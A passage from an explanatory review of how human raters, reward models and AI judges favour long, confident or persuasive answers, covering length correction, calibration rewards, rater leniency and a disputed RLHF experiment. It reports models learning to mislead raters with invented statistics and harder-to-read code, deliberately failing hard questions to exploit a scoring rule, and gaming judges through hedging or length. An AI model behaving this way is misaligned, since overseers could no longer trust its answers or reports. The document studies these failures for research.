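The logistic function is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model term measures how well the model does apart from length, and the instruction term accounts for the model being better suited to some tasks than others. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one.

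After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer, φ is 1, and the other two terms add up to −0.40. The length term is then 0.76, so the model wins 59 percent of comparisons. Without the length term, the estimate falls to 40 percent, which ranks the model below the baseline instead of above it.

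When applied to real models, the correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6 percent. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. This is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length, deliberately or not. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

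People who vote in Chatbot Arena also favour longer answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the same idea to their votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024). They added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model to remove the advantage that style gave a chatbot's score. The ranking changed, which helped to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini had placed so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

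These corrections remove the statistical effect of length, whether it comes from padding or useful detail. If better models write longer answers because they explain more, the regression may subtract some of their real advantage. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of the method to emotional tone, acknowledges the similar problem that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

Hu and colleagues criticize AlpacaEval's length correction because its scores differ from people's preferences. It gave GPT-4's concise answers a score of 35.2 percent, although people preferred them to the standard answers only 10.8 percent of the time. But the correction estimates the result at equal length, so it is fairer to compare its score with how often people preferred the concise answers to others of similar length, which was 29.6 percent. By that comparison, the correction was off by 2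 to 10 percentage points across the three instructions.

Correcting scores for length still leaves some room for manipulation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected score varied between 23 and 29 percent when researchers changed only the length they requested.

### Whether people shorten or lengthen what they edit

A rater who chooses between two answers can't change the length of either, but an editor can cut the padding and keep the information. Edits could therefore show more clearly what people want.

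People's edits can make AI writing longer or shorter. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) describes edits that make the writing more specific, which may add words, and others that remove needless flourishes and clichés. *HelpSteer3* (2025) is a much larger collection, with more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 regions. Some of them wrote feedback on a model's answer, and a separate group then edited the answer to follow it. An edit that lengthens an answer in that dataset may therefore reflect the feedback rather than the editor's own preference.

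None of this shows whether people shorten or lengthen AI text on balance. Comparing word counts before and after each edit would, but editors who cut text may not prefer shorter answers, because deleting a sentence takes less effort than researching and writing a new one. If editors mostly cut, training a reward model to prefer edited text to the original draft would favour shorter answers, while ordinary comparisons between two answers would still favour longer ones.

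## Raters who favour answers that sound sure

A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia can sound sure ("It's definitely Canberra") or hedge ("I think it's Canberra"). It can also give a number, such as 90 percent confidence. When it doesn't know the answer, it can guess or admit ignorance. Wording, numerical confidence and guessing each need separate evidence, because raters might dislike hedging without caring about numbers, and a model might guess at every question while wording its guesses cautiously.

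Confidence is an error only when it doesn't match how often the answers are right. A model is calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right, then answers another 40 with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 75 percent on the first group, 15 points below its stated confidence, and 60 percent on the second, which matches. The expected calibration error weights each gap by the group's share of the questions, which here gives 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that picked at random among four choices and always stated 25 percent confidence would have an error close to zero.

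### Factual errors in an assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people miss more mistakes when the text sounds sure. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively, or to sound cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Crowdworkers then marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

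| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The researchers' own rates are rough because they checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so 24.6 percent is about 14 answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instructions changed more than the tone.

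Other crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality. Those scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed, and the cautious answers scored lowest. Hosking and colleagues point out that answers might seem more assertive because they are good.

The researchers also found a hint that training increases assertiveness. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores in a different way. But the two models differ in many other respects, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

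### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in four public preference datasets, one of them synthetic. They searched for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones. Certainty was also slightly rarer in the chosen texts, at 2.72 percent compared with 2.95 percent in the rejected ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if raters liked certainty.

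The raters disliked hedging but did not favour certainty. They chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones, and plain texts beat emphatic ones by 9 percent.

But a plain statement already sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on answers with emphatic ones. They chose to look up about 90 percent of the hedged answers.

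The hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, so the counts don't show that raters were wrong to reject them. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32 percent of the time and emphatic ones 53 percent. If hedged texts in the preference data were also less likely to be right, some of the raters' dislike was justified.

### Experiments with hedged answers

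A fairer test changes only the wording. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) gave people advice from GPT during a word game, and plain advice left them more satisfied than advice with added hedges or emphasis. The datasets show the same order of preference. But *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty raised trust, satisfaction and performance, compared with wording that was too sure or not sure enough.

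Both results could hold if people resent a hedge on good advice and value one on bad advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) offers some support for this. When hedges appeared only on an AI partner's wrong turns, people accepted 34 percent of those turns instead of 59 percent, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. In another version, the hedges followed the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The experiment shows that people can use a well-placed hedge, but not that they would rate it highly.

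Measured ratings suggest that raters mildly dislike hedging and tend to miss errors in assertive text, but this evidence is more limited and mixed than some papers assume. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, bases its experiment on the premise that a confident tone inflates trust even in wrong answers, and cites earlier work for it.

AI judges also seem to mark down hedged writing. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports a test on 504 scientific papers in which adding hedges to confidently worded versions lowered the review scores given by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When such judges supply preference data, a bias against hedging can enter training even if no human rates the answers.

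### The same answer with a different confidence score

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model trained on the four datasets. It gave plain replies to questions about capital cities an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The data show the same order, which is good evidence that the model inherited its preferences from them.

The gap also looks much larger, since under the Bradley-Terry rule a lead of 5.9 points means that people would choose the plain reply more than 99 percent of the time. But the two figures aren't on the same scale, because the replies in this test differed mainly in their opening words, while the texts that raters compared differed in many ways. Newer reward models have the problem too. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), hedging a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percent on average.

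In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested confidence stated in numbers instead of words. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that labels one answer in each pair as better, and added a line stating a confidence of either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 out of 10. Every reward model they tried tended to favour the high-confidence copy of an answer over the low-confidence one, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the models chose the worse answer much more often.

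Raters probably did not teach this preference directly, because the usual training data rarely include confidence scores. The models may have learned to penalise hedged wording and extended the penalty to low confidence scores, or they may rate an answer lower when it ends with "2 out of 10" because that resembles a bad grade. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What training did to stated confidence

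Leng and colleagues asked four models to rate their own confidence. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale for the two models that had been through preference training and were more spread out for the two that had not.

Ordinary RLHF increased calibration error in fewer than half of Leng and colleagues' 24 comparisons, although they write that it made calibration worse. The comparisons covered two models, six sets of questions and two ways of prompting. One reason for the mixed results is that the models also became more accurate. On school mathematics problems solved step by step, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points. Those figures imply that its stated confidence was close to 100 percent both before and after RLHF, and that the error fell because more of its answers were right.

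The damage is easier to see when about a quarter of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, which gave the reward model's preference for high numbers something to act on. These are Llama 3's results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions:

| Version of Llama 3 | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 41% | 46 points | 87% |
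| Ordinary RLHF | 47% | 43 points | 89% |
| RLHF with confidence prompts | 44% | 55 points | 99% |
| First repair (PPO-M) | 47% | 40 points | 87% |
| Second repair (PPO-C) | 45% | 35 points | 79% |

The last column adds the other two before rounding, on the assumption that the model is overconfident at every level.

Both repairs take their names from PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer. If raters had chosen the answer, the high-confidence copy should score higher, and if they had rejected it, the low-confidence copy should. The penalty for each pair of answers is

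−log P(high beats low, chosen answer) − log P(low beats high, rejected answer)

where the Bradley-Terry rule gives each probability P.

PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is. It removes the confidence statement, scores the answer alone, and then adjusts that score:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 when the model states 90 percent confidence and 1.2 when it states 10 percent. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90 percent confidence and 0.8 at 10 percent.

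Neither repair checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M relies on people's choices and PPO-C on the reward model's scores, so a rater who is persuaded by an assertive mistake still teaches the model to be confident about it. PPO-C also discourages intermediate figures such as 70 percent. Its adjustment changes linearly with s, so the model gets the most reward by stating 100 percent for any answer it expects to score above average and 0 percent for any other. Both repairs still reduced the error, but the better one here left a model that was 79 percent confident and 45 percent right.

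### When a reward for confidence is biased

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards make honest confidence the best choice. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of c. It earns f(c) if it is right and g(c) if it is wrong, so

expected reward = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

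The table compares three possible rewards for a model that is right 60 percent of the time. Each reward includes one point for a correct answer. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Stated confidence (c) | Plus a bonus of c/2 | Minus the gap between c and the outcome | Minus the square of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.12 | **0.36** |
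| 80% | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100% | **1.10** | **0.20** | 0.20 |

The bonus resembles the bias that Leng and colleagues found, and a model earns the most from it by stating 100 percent confidence, whatever it knows. The plain gap also rewards extreme statements, although it looks fair. Its expected reward is (2p − 1) × c, where p is the probability that the answer is right and c is the stated confidence. A model therefore earns the most by claiming certainty when p is even slightly above one half, and no confidence when p is even slightly below.

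Squaring the gap solves this. The expected reward becomes

2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. A reward with this property is a proper scoring rule, and this one adds a point for correctness to the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced the combination for training language models.

Without the point for correctness, a model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, given with 60 percent confidence, scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0 percent confidence scores 0. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5, on the Brier score alone, it almost never answered correctly.

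Doubling the penalty makes the problem subtler. An honest attempt is then worth p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50 percent, so the model gets more reward by deliberately failing hard questions. On questions with some of the source material removed, a model trained this way got 53 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones right, compared with 63 and 21 percent for a model rewarded only for correctness. Sometimes the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy fell to near zero on one set of mathematics problems but almost didn't change on another.

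Models can exploit wording in a similar way. A model trained to caption images can raise its score from the judge by hedging systematically, so *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a penalty for excess hedging. Each caption is allowed some hedges without penalty, and longer captions are allowed more. Each hedge beyond that limit cuts the reward by about 10 percent.

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers were generally the most overconfident. The reward didn't depend on how accurately a model stated its confidence, and it came from answer keys, so raters' preferences didn't affect it. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty also raised stated confidence, which is another way models can become overconfident without raters' influence.

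Even a proper scoring rule teaches a model to state accurate confidence only if the verdicts used for scoring are correct. If those verdicts had come from the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a model would have learned to state 98 percent confidence that its assertive answers contained no factual errors. By the researchers' count, the right figure was about 75 percent.

### How often current models guess

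If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Tan and colleagues describe a remedy from Kalai and colleagues, who subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, measures guessing with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions in six fields. Its main index gives credit for right answers, deducts for wrong ones, and does not penalize a model for declining. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it either answered wrongly or declined. In one round of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, but xAI's Grok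 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent.

A model can have a low rate and still know little. In newer results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 67 percent, and had an index of 43. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 24 percent of the questions wrong, so it guessed on roughly seven in ten of the questions it didn't get right.

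The difference between Grok 4.20 and Claude Fable 5.1 shows that frequent guessing is not inevitable, but not why some models do it. Raters could be part of the reason. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality score more than any other error, and much more than a factual mistake. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people rated definite answers 46 points more confident than refusals, but correct answers only 10 points more confident than made-up ones. A rater who judged answers by how confident they seemed would mark down refusals and miss most of the made-up answers.

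Automatic grading also pushes models towards answers that sound sure, even without raters. Artificial Analysis argued in 2025 that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question.

Telling a model that mistakes are penalised has only a limited effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts that gave one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and took away 25 for a mistake, so answering made sense only if the model was more than 96 percent certain. On graduate-level science questions, which the models tested answered correctly between 24 and 74 percent of the time, GPT-4o declined only about 21 percent of the questions even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points.

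## Raters who approve wrong work

A rater can err by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. A rater is lenient if the first error is more likely than the second, and severe if it is less likely. Measuring leniency requires an answer key and a separate rate for each error, because a rater may approve many answers only because many are right, just as a learning agent may receive more praise than criticism only because it is doing well.

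Suppose a rater approves 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. The table shows what happens when this rater checks three batches of 1,000 answers.

| Right answers in the batch | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 50 | 600 |
| 750 | 75 | 75 | 750 |
| 900 | 30 | 90 | 840 |

A rater who is equally lenient with every batch of work can make one batch look better than it is and another look worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this pattern for AI judges. The same error rates overstate accuracy when little of the work is right and understate it when most of it is right. An average score that is too low therefore doesn't prove that the raters are severe.

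### Estimating severity with a Rasch model

Without an answer key, researchers can still estimate how strict raters are compared with one another, as long as their assignments overlap. Specialists in educational testing do this with Rasch models, which in their simplest form state that

ln(chance of a good rating / chance of a bad rating) = quality of the work − severity of the rater

A rater with a severity of 0 gives an essay with a quality of 1 a good rating 73 percent of the time. The figure is 50 percent for a stricter rater, with a severity of 1, and 88 percent for a lenient one, with a severity of −1. Software estimates the qualities and severities that best fit all the ratings. A rater who gives lower marks than colleagues do for the same essays gets a higher severity, and an essay that only strict raters saw gets a somewhat higher quality than its marks alone would suggest. Fuller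 versions add more terms. In a study of ratings of summaries, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) subtracts from quality not only severity but also a term for the criterion and another for the step from one mark to the next.

The model only measures differences. Adding one point to every quality and every severity leaves its predictions unchanged, so they are the same for a lenient panel as for a good batch of essays. Researchers have to set the scale using something outside the panel.

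In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human raters. Each model rated 70 social media comments for signs of hate speech, and more than 200 people had already rated each comment. All nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median person did. The formula for rater severity counts this as low severity, because a higher rating means more hateful, even though the models judged the commenters more harshly. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52).

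A single severity score didn't describe these models well. They were more likely than their scores predicted to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. All nine had a lower threshold for comments aimed at Muslims. Most statistical models of rater behaviour assume that a rater is equally strict with everyone, an assumption that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic.

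### When leniency cancels out

Severity that applies equally to all work cancels out of comparisons, as general generosity does, and it need not change rankings. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), language models marked other models' answers to trivia questions. One judge, Mistral 7B, often disagreed with people about individual answers but ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did.

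Leniency toward one kind of work can distort rankings. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three models grade chatbot messages about mental health and similar subjects on a scale of 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the highest scores overall, which alone would not have changed any ranking. But it gave messages from its own model an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same messages an average of 3.16.

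Raters can be more lenient toward persuasive mistakes in the same way. For example, crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive answers. Like a bonus for length, this extra leniency remains when raters compare the answer with a plain correct one, and a reward model can learn it.

### An experiment with raters under time pressure

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers:

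- In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens.
- In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

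The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had been trained with RLHF. They stated their confidence that each answer was right, and the researchers counted anything above 50 percent as approval. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

These raters did not supply the training signal. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on people's verdicts about similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. Human verdicts matched this reward more closely than they matched true correctness.

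| Before and after RLHF | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how raters responded to two wrong answers to the same question. After training with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

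The raters hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540). The error rate rose for at least 71 percent of raters in each of the three setups.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. It once made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments for wrong answers were also consistent, whereas the untrained model's sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent, and the rater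 caught its mistake.

The researchers also trained models with a reward based on true correctness. These models got more answers right, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it did under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the main cause was the reward, not RLHF in general.

### How training can make fair raters lenient

Wen and colleagues showed that raters became easier to fool, but did not report how often raters rejected right answers, which is also needed to measure leniency. There is reason to expect raters to approve wrong answers more often and reject right ones less often, because training pushes a model toward anything raters approve, including mistakes they miss, and away from anything they reject, including right answers they fail to recognize.

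In a hypothetical example, raters start out balanced, as likely to approve a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Among the wrong answers, 80 percent have an obvious flaw, and raters approve 20 percent of these. The other 20 percent have a well-hidden flaw, and raters approve 80 percent of these. Overall, raters approve 32 percent of wrong answers. Among the right answers, 80 percent are clear, and raters approve 80 percent of these. The other 20 percent are confusing, and raters approve only 20 percent of these. Overall, raters reject 32 percent of right answers.

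Now let the reward be an answer's chance of approval, and apply the reweighting formula that Shapira and colleagues analyzed for sycophancy, at a pressure of 5:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 32% | 70% |
| Right answers rejected | 32% | 21% |

Each rater would still give the same verdict on any particular answer, but 83 percent of the wrong answers now have well-hidden flaws, up from 20 percent, and confusing right answers have almost vanished. The raters would look very lenient if tested on the trained model's work, although much of that leniency comes from how training changed the answers. A rater's error rates depend on both the rater and the work, so raters tested on an early model may do far worse on a later one.

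This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. The model can also become more accurate at the same time, if right answers win approval more often than wrong ones and it can produce more of them.

### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how typical the training in this experiment was. They reviewed the code and found that training had cut the passages off after 482 tokens, usually leaving too little text to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

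They then repeated the version based on Arena votes with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the original. Shortening the passages again lowered accuracy substantially, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original, so the model and the prompt also mattered.

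Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. But their raters did have the passage, and the original paper presents the training as standard practice.

The replication covered only one of the three setups and involved no human raters. Training also cut off about 30 percent of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

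The human measurements still show that people approved more of these models' wrong answers after training, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size. The shortened passages usually left the reading model unable to find the right answer, and a model that can't find the right answer can gain reward only by making its wrong ones more convincing.

### Language models as judges

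Developers now often use language models to check work, and some of these judges are very lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, which hid the problem. Given 1,000 pieces of feedback, a judge that accepted exactly 96 percent of valid feedback and rejected exactly 25 percent of invalid feedback would accept 888 of the 925 valid pieces and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones. It would be right 91 percent of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything. If its error rates were the same for every system, it would rank the systems in the right order but shrink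 a 10-point difference in validity to about 2 points.

Combining the judges' verdicts reduced errors but still let most of the invalid feedback through. The worst single judge's estimate of a system's share of valid feedback was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, or to 4.8 once the researchers had repaired missing verdicts, but it rejected only 19 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but caught only 31 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter, rejecting 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback, but it accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback. The largest error by any single judge was an underestimate, rating 75 percent of a system's feedback valid when the true figure was 93 percent.

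Results on other tasks are mixed. Thakur and colleagues found that their trivia judges tended to be lenient, but the judges that agreed best with people wrongly rejected answers more often than they wrongly approved them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which language models gave essays lower scores than people did and penalized small errors that people overlooked.

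Scores on a single task can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 agreed about equally well with human graders on which essays were better. Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. Asking the same judge several times made its scores steadier but no more accurate, as one would expect of a directional bias.

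### Cues that make judges too harsh

The judges in those studies mostly read text. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could also run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. They recorded each judge's verdict, then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

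The table covers only cases where the judge had been right before seeing the note.

| Task | Correct work the judges then failed | Flawed work the judges then passed |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks (AJ-Bench Postgres) | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks (AJ-Bench Filesystem) | 50% | 18% |
| Web research (AJ-Bench Deep Search) | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench-Verified) | 21% | 36% |

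On the first four sets of tasks, it was easier to persuade a judge to fail correct work than to pass flawed work. Plausibly, this is because a judge needs only one unmet requirement to fail a piece of work, but must find every requirement met to pass it. In one example, a judge had accepted a footnote as a sufficient reference, but decided after the note that the missing link was enough to fail the work.

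The pattern reversed for software repairs. Brown and colleagues suspect this is partly because the agents' records usually contained tests that the agents had run and passed. A passing test gives the judge a reason to resist a false claim that the repair failed, but it makes a false claim of success easier to believe when the repair did fail. The researchers also suspect that the judges had seen this widely used benchmark in training. They did not test either explanation.

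In at least two-thirds of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges in the study investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

This is consistent with the leniency that Jain and colleagues measured. Their judges made mistakes without being given a suggestion, while the notes tested which way a judge gives in to a false one. A judge could miss most errors when left alone and still mark good work as wrong when told to expect a failure.

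### Is leniency a general tendency?

Whether raters are lenient seems to depend most on the task. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that either people or language models are lenient. A hidden bug or subtly wrong advice is easy to miss, and a judge who looks for faults and finds none will approve the work. An essay usually has small, visible faults that a strict judge can penalize.

Raters in a hurry should also find fewer hidden faults. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for passages whose answer key came from people with no time limit. But each task had only one time limit, so the experiment can't show the effect of giving raters more time.

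The share of valid work determines whether leniency inflates the overall score. A judge that accepts 96 percent of valid work and rejects 25 percent of invalid work overstates the quality of any batch that is less than about 95 percent valid. Above that level, it wrongly rejects more work than it wrongly approves, so the score is too low.

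## Whether a model's bias comes from its raters

A reward model can share a human bias without having learned it from human raters. Every reward model starts out as a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text (pretraining) and has usually had some training in following instructions. It may therefore favour lists or flattery before it sees any human judgments. AI systems also often label the training data, so the judgments it learns from may not be human.

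Researchers can separate the raters' influence from other causes of a model's bias by holding part of the process constant. They can show people and reward models the same answers, train different language models on the same judgments, or test one model before and after its later training.

### The same answers for people and reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features that language models tend to overuse: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 matched pairs of answers, which they call counterfactual pairs. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Most of the questions for vagueness were about research on language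 technology.

The language model GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers, which creates a problem. If it turns an answer into a list, it may correct the typos at the same time, and a comparison with the original would then measure the effect of both changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. The second rewrite removes the list again, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other. In this invented example, a list adds 0.5 to an answer's score and typos subtract 0.3:

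| Version | List | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | No | 1.8 |
| Second rewrite | No | No | 1.3 |

The list is worth 0.5, which is the difference between the two rewrites, neither of which has typos. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 0.8 because that difference also includes the effect of the original's typos.

Reber and colleagues prove that this method is right on average under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether GPT-4o is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must be separate from the feature's. Length probably breaks the first condition. GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else, but making an answer longer means adding content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gained advice to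 jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day.

The pairs for lists may also contain a mistake. The paper's printed instruction for removing a list is the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, some of the "plain" versions may still have been lists.

The researchers recruited 300 online workers for each of four features and had three people judge every pair. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge. The majority vote counted as the human preference. Four open reward models then scored the same pairs.

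### Where the models matched people

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a model chose the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice conflicted with the human majority. (It has nothing to do with whether a model's stated confidence is accurate.)

On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The last column of this table follows from the paper's agreement rates, which leave out ties:

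| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | All three judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About as often | 42% of pairs |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 57% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 22% |

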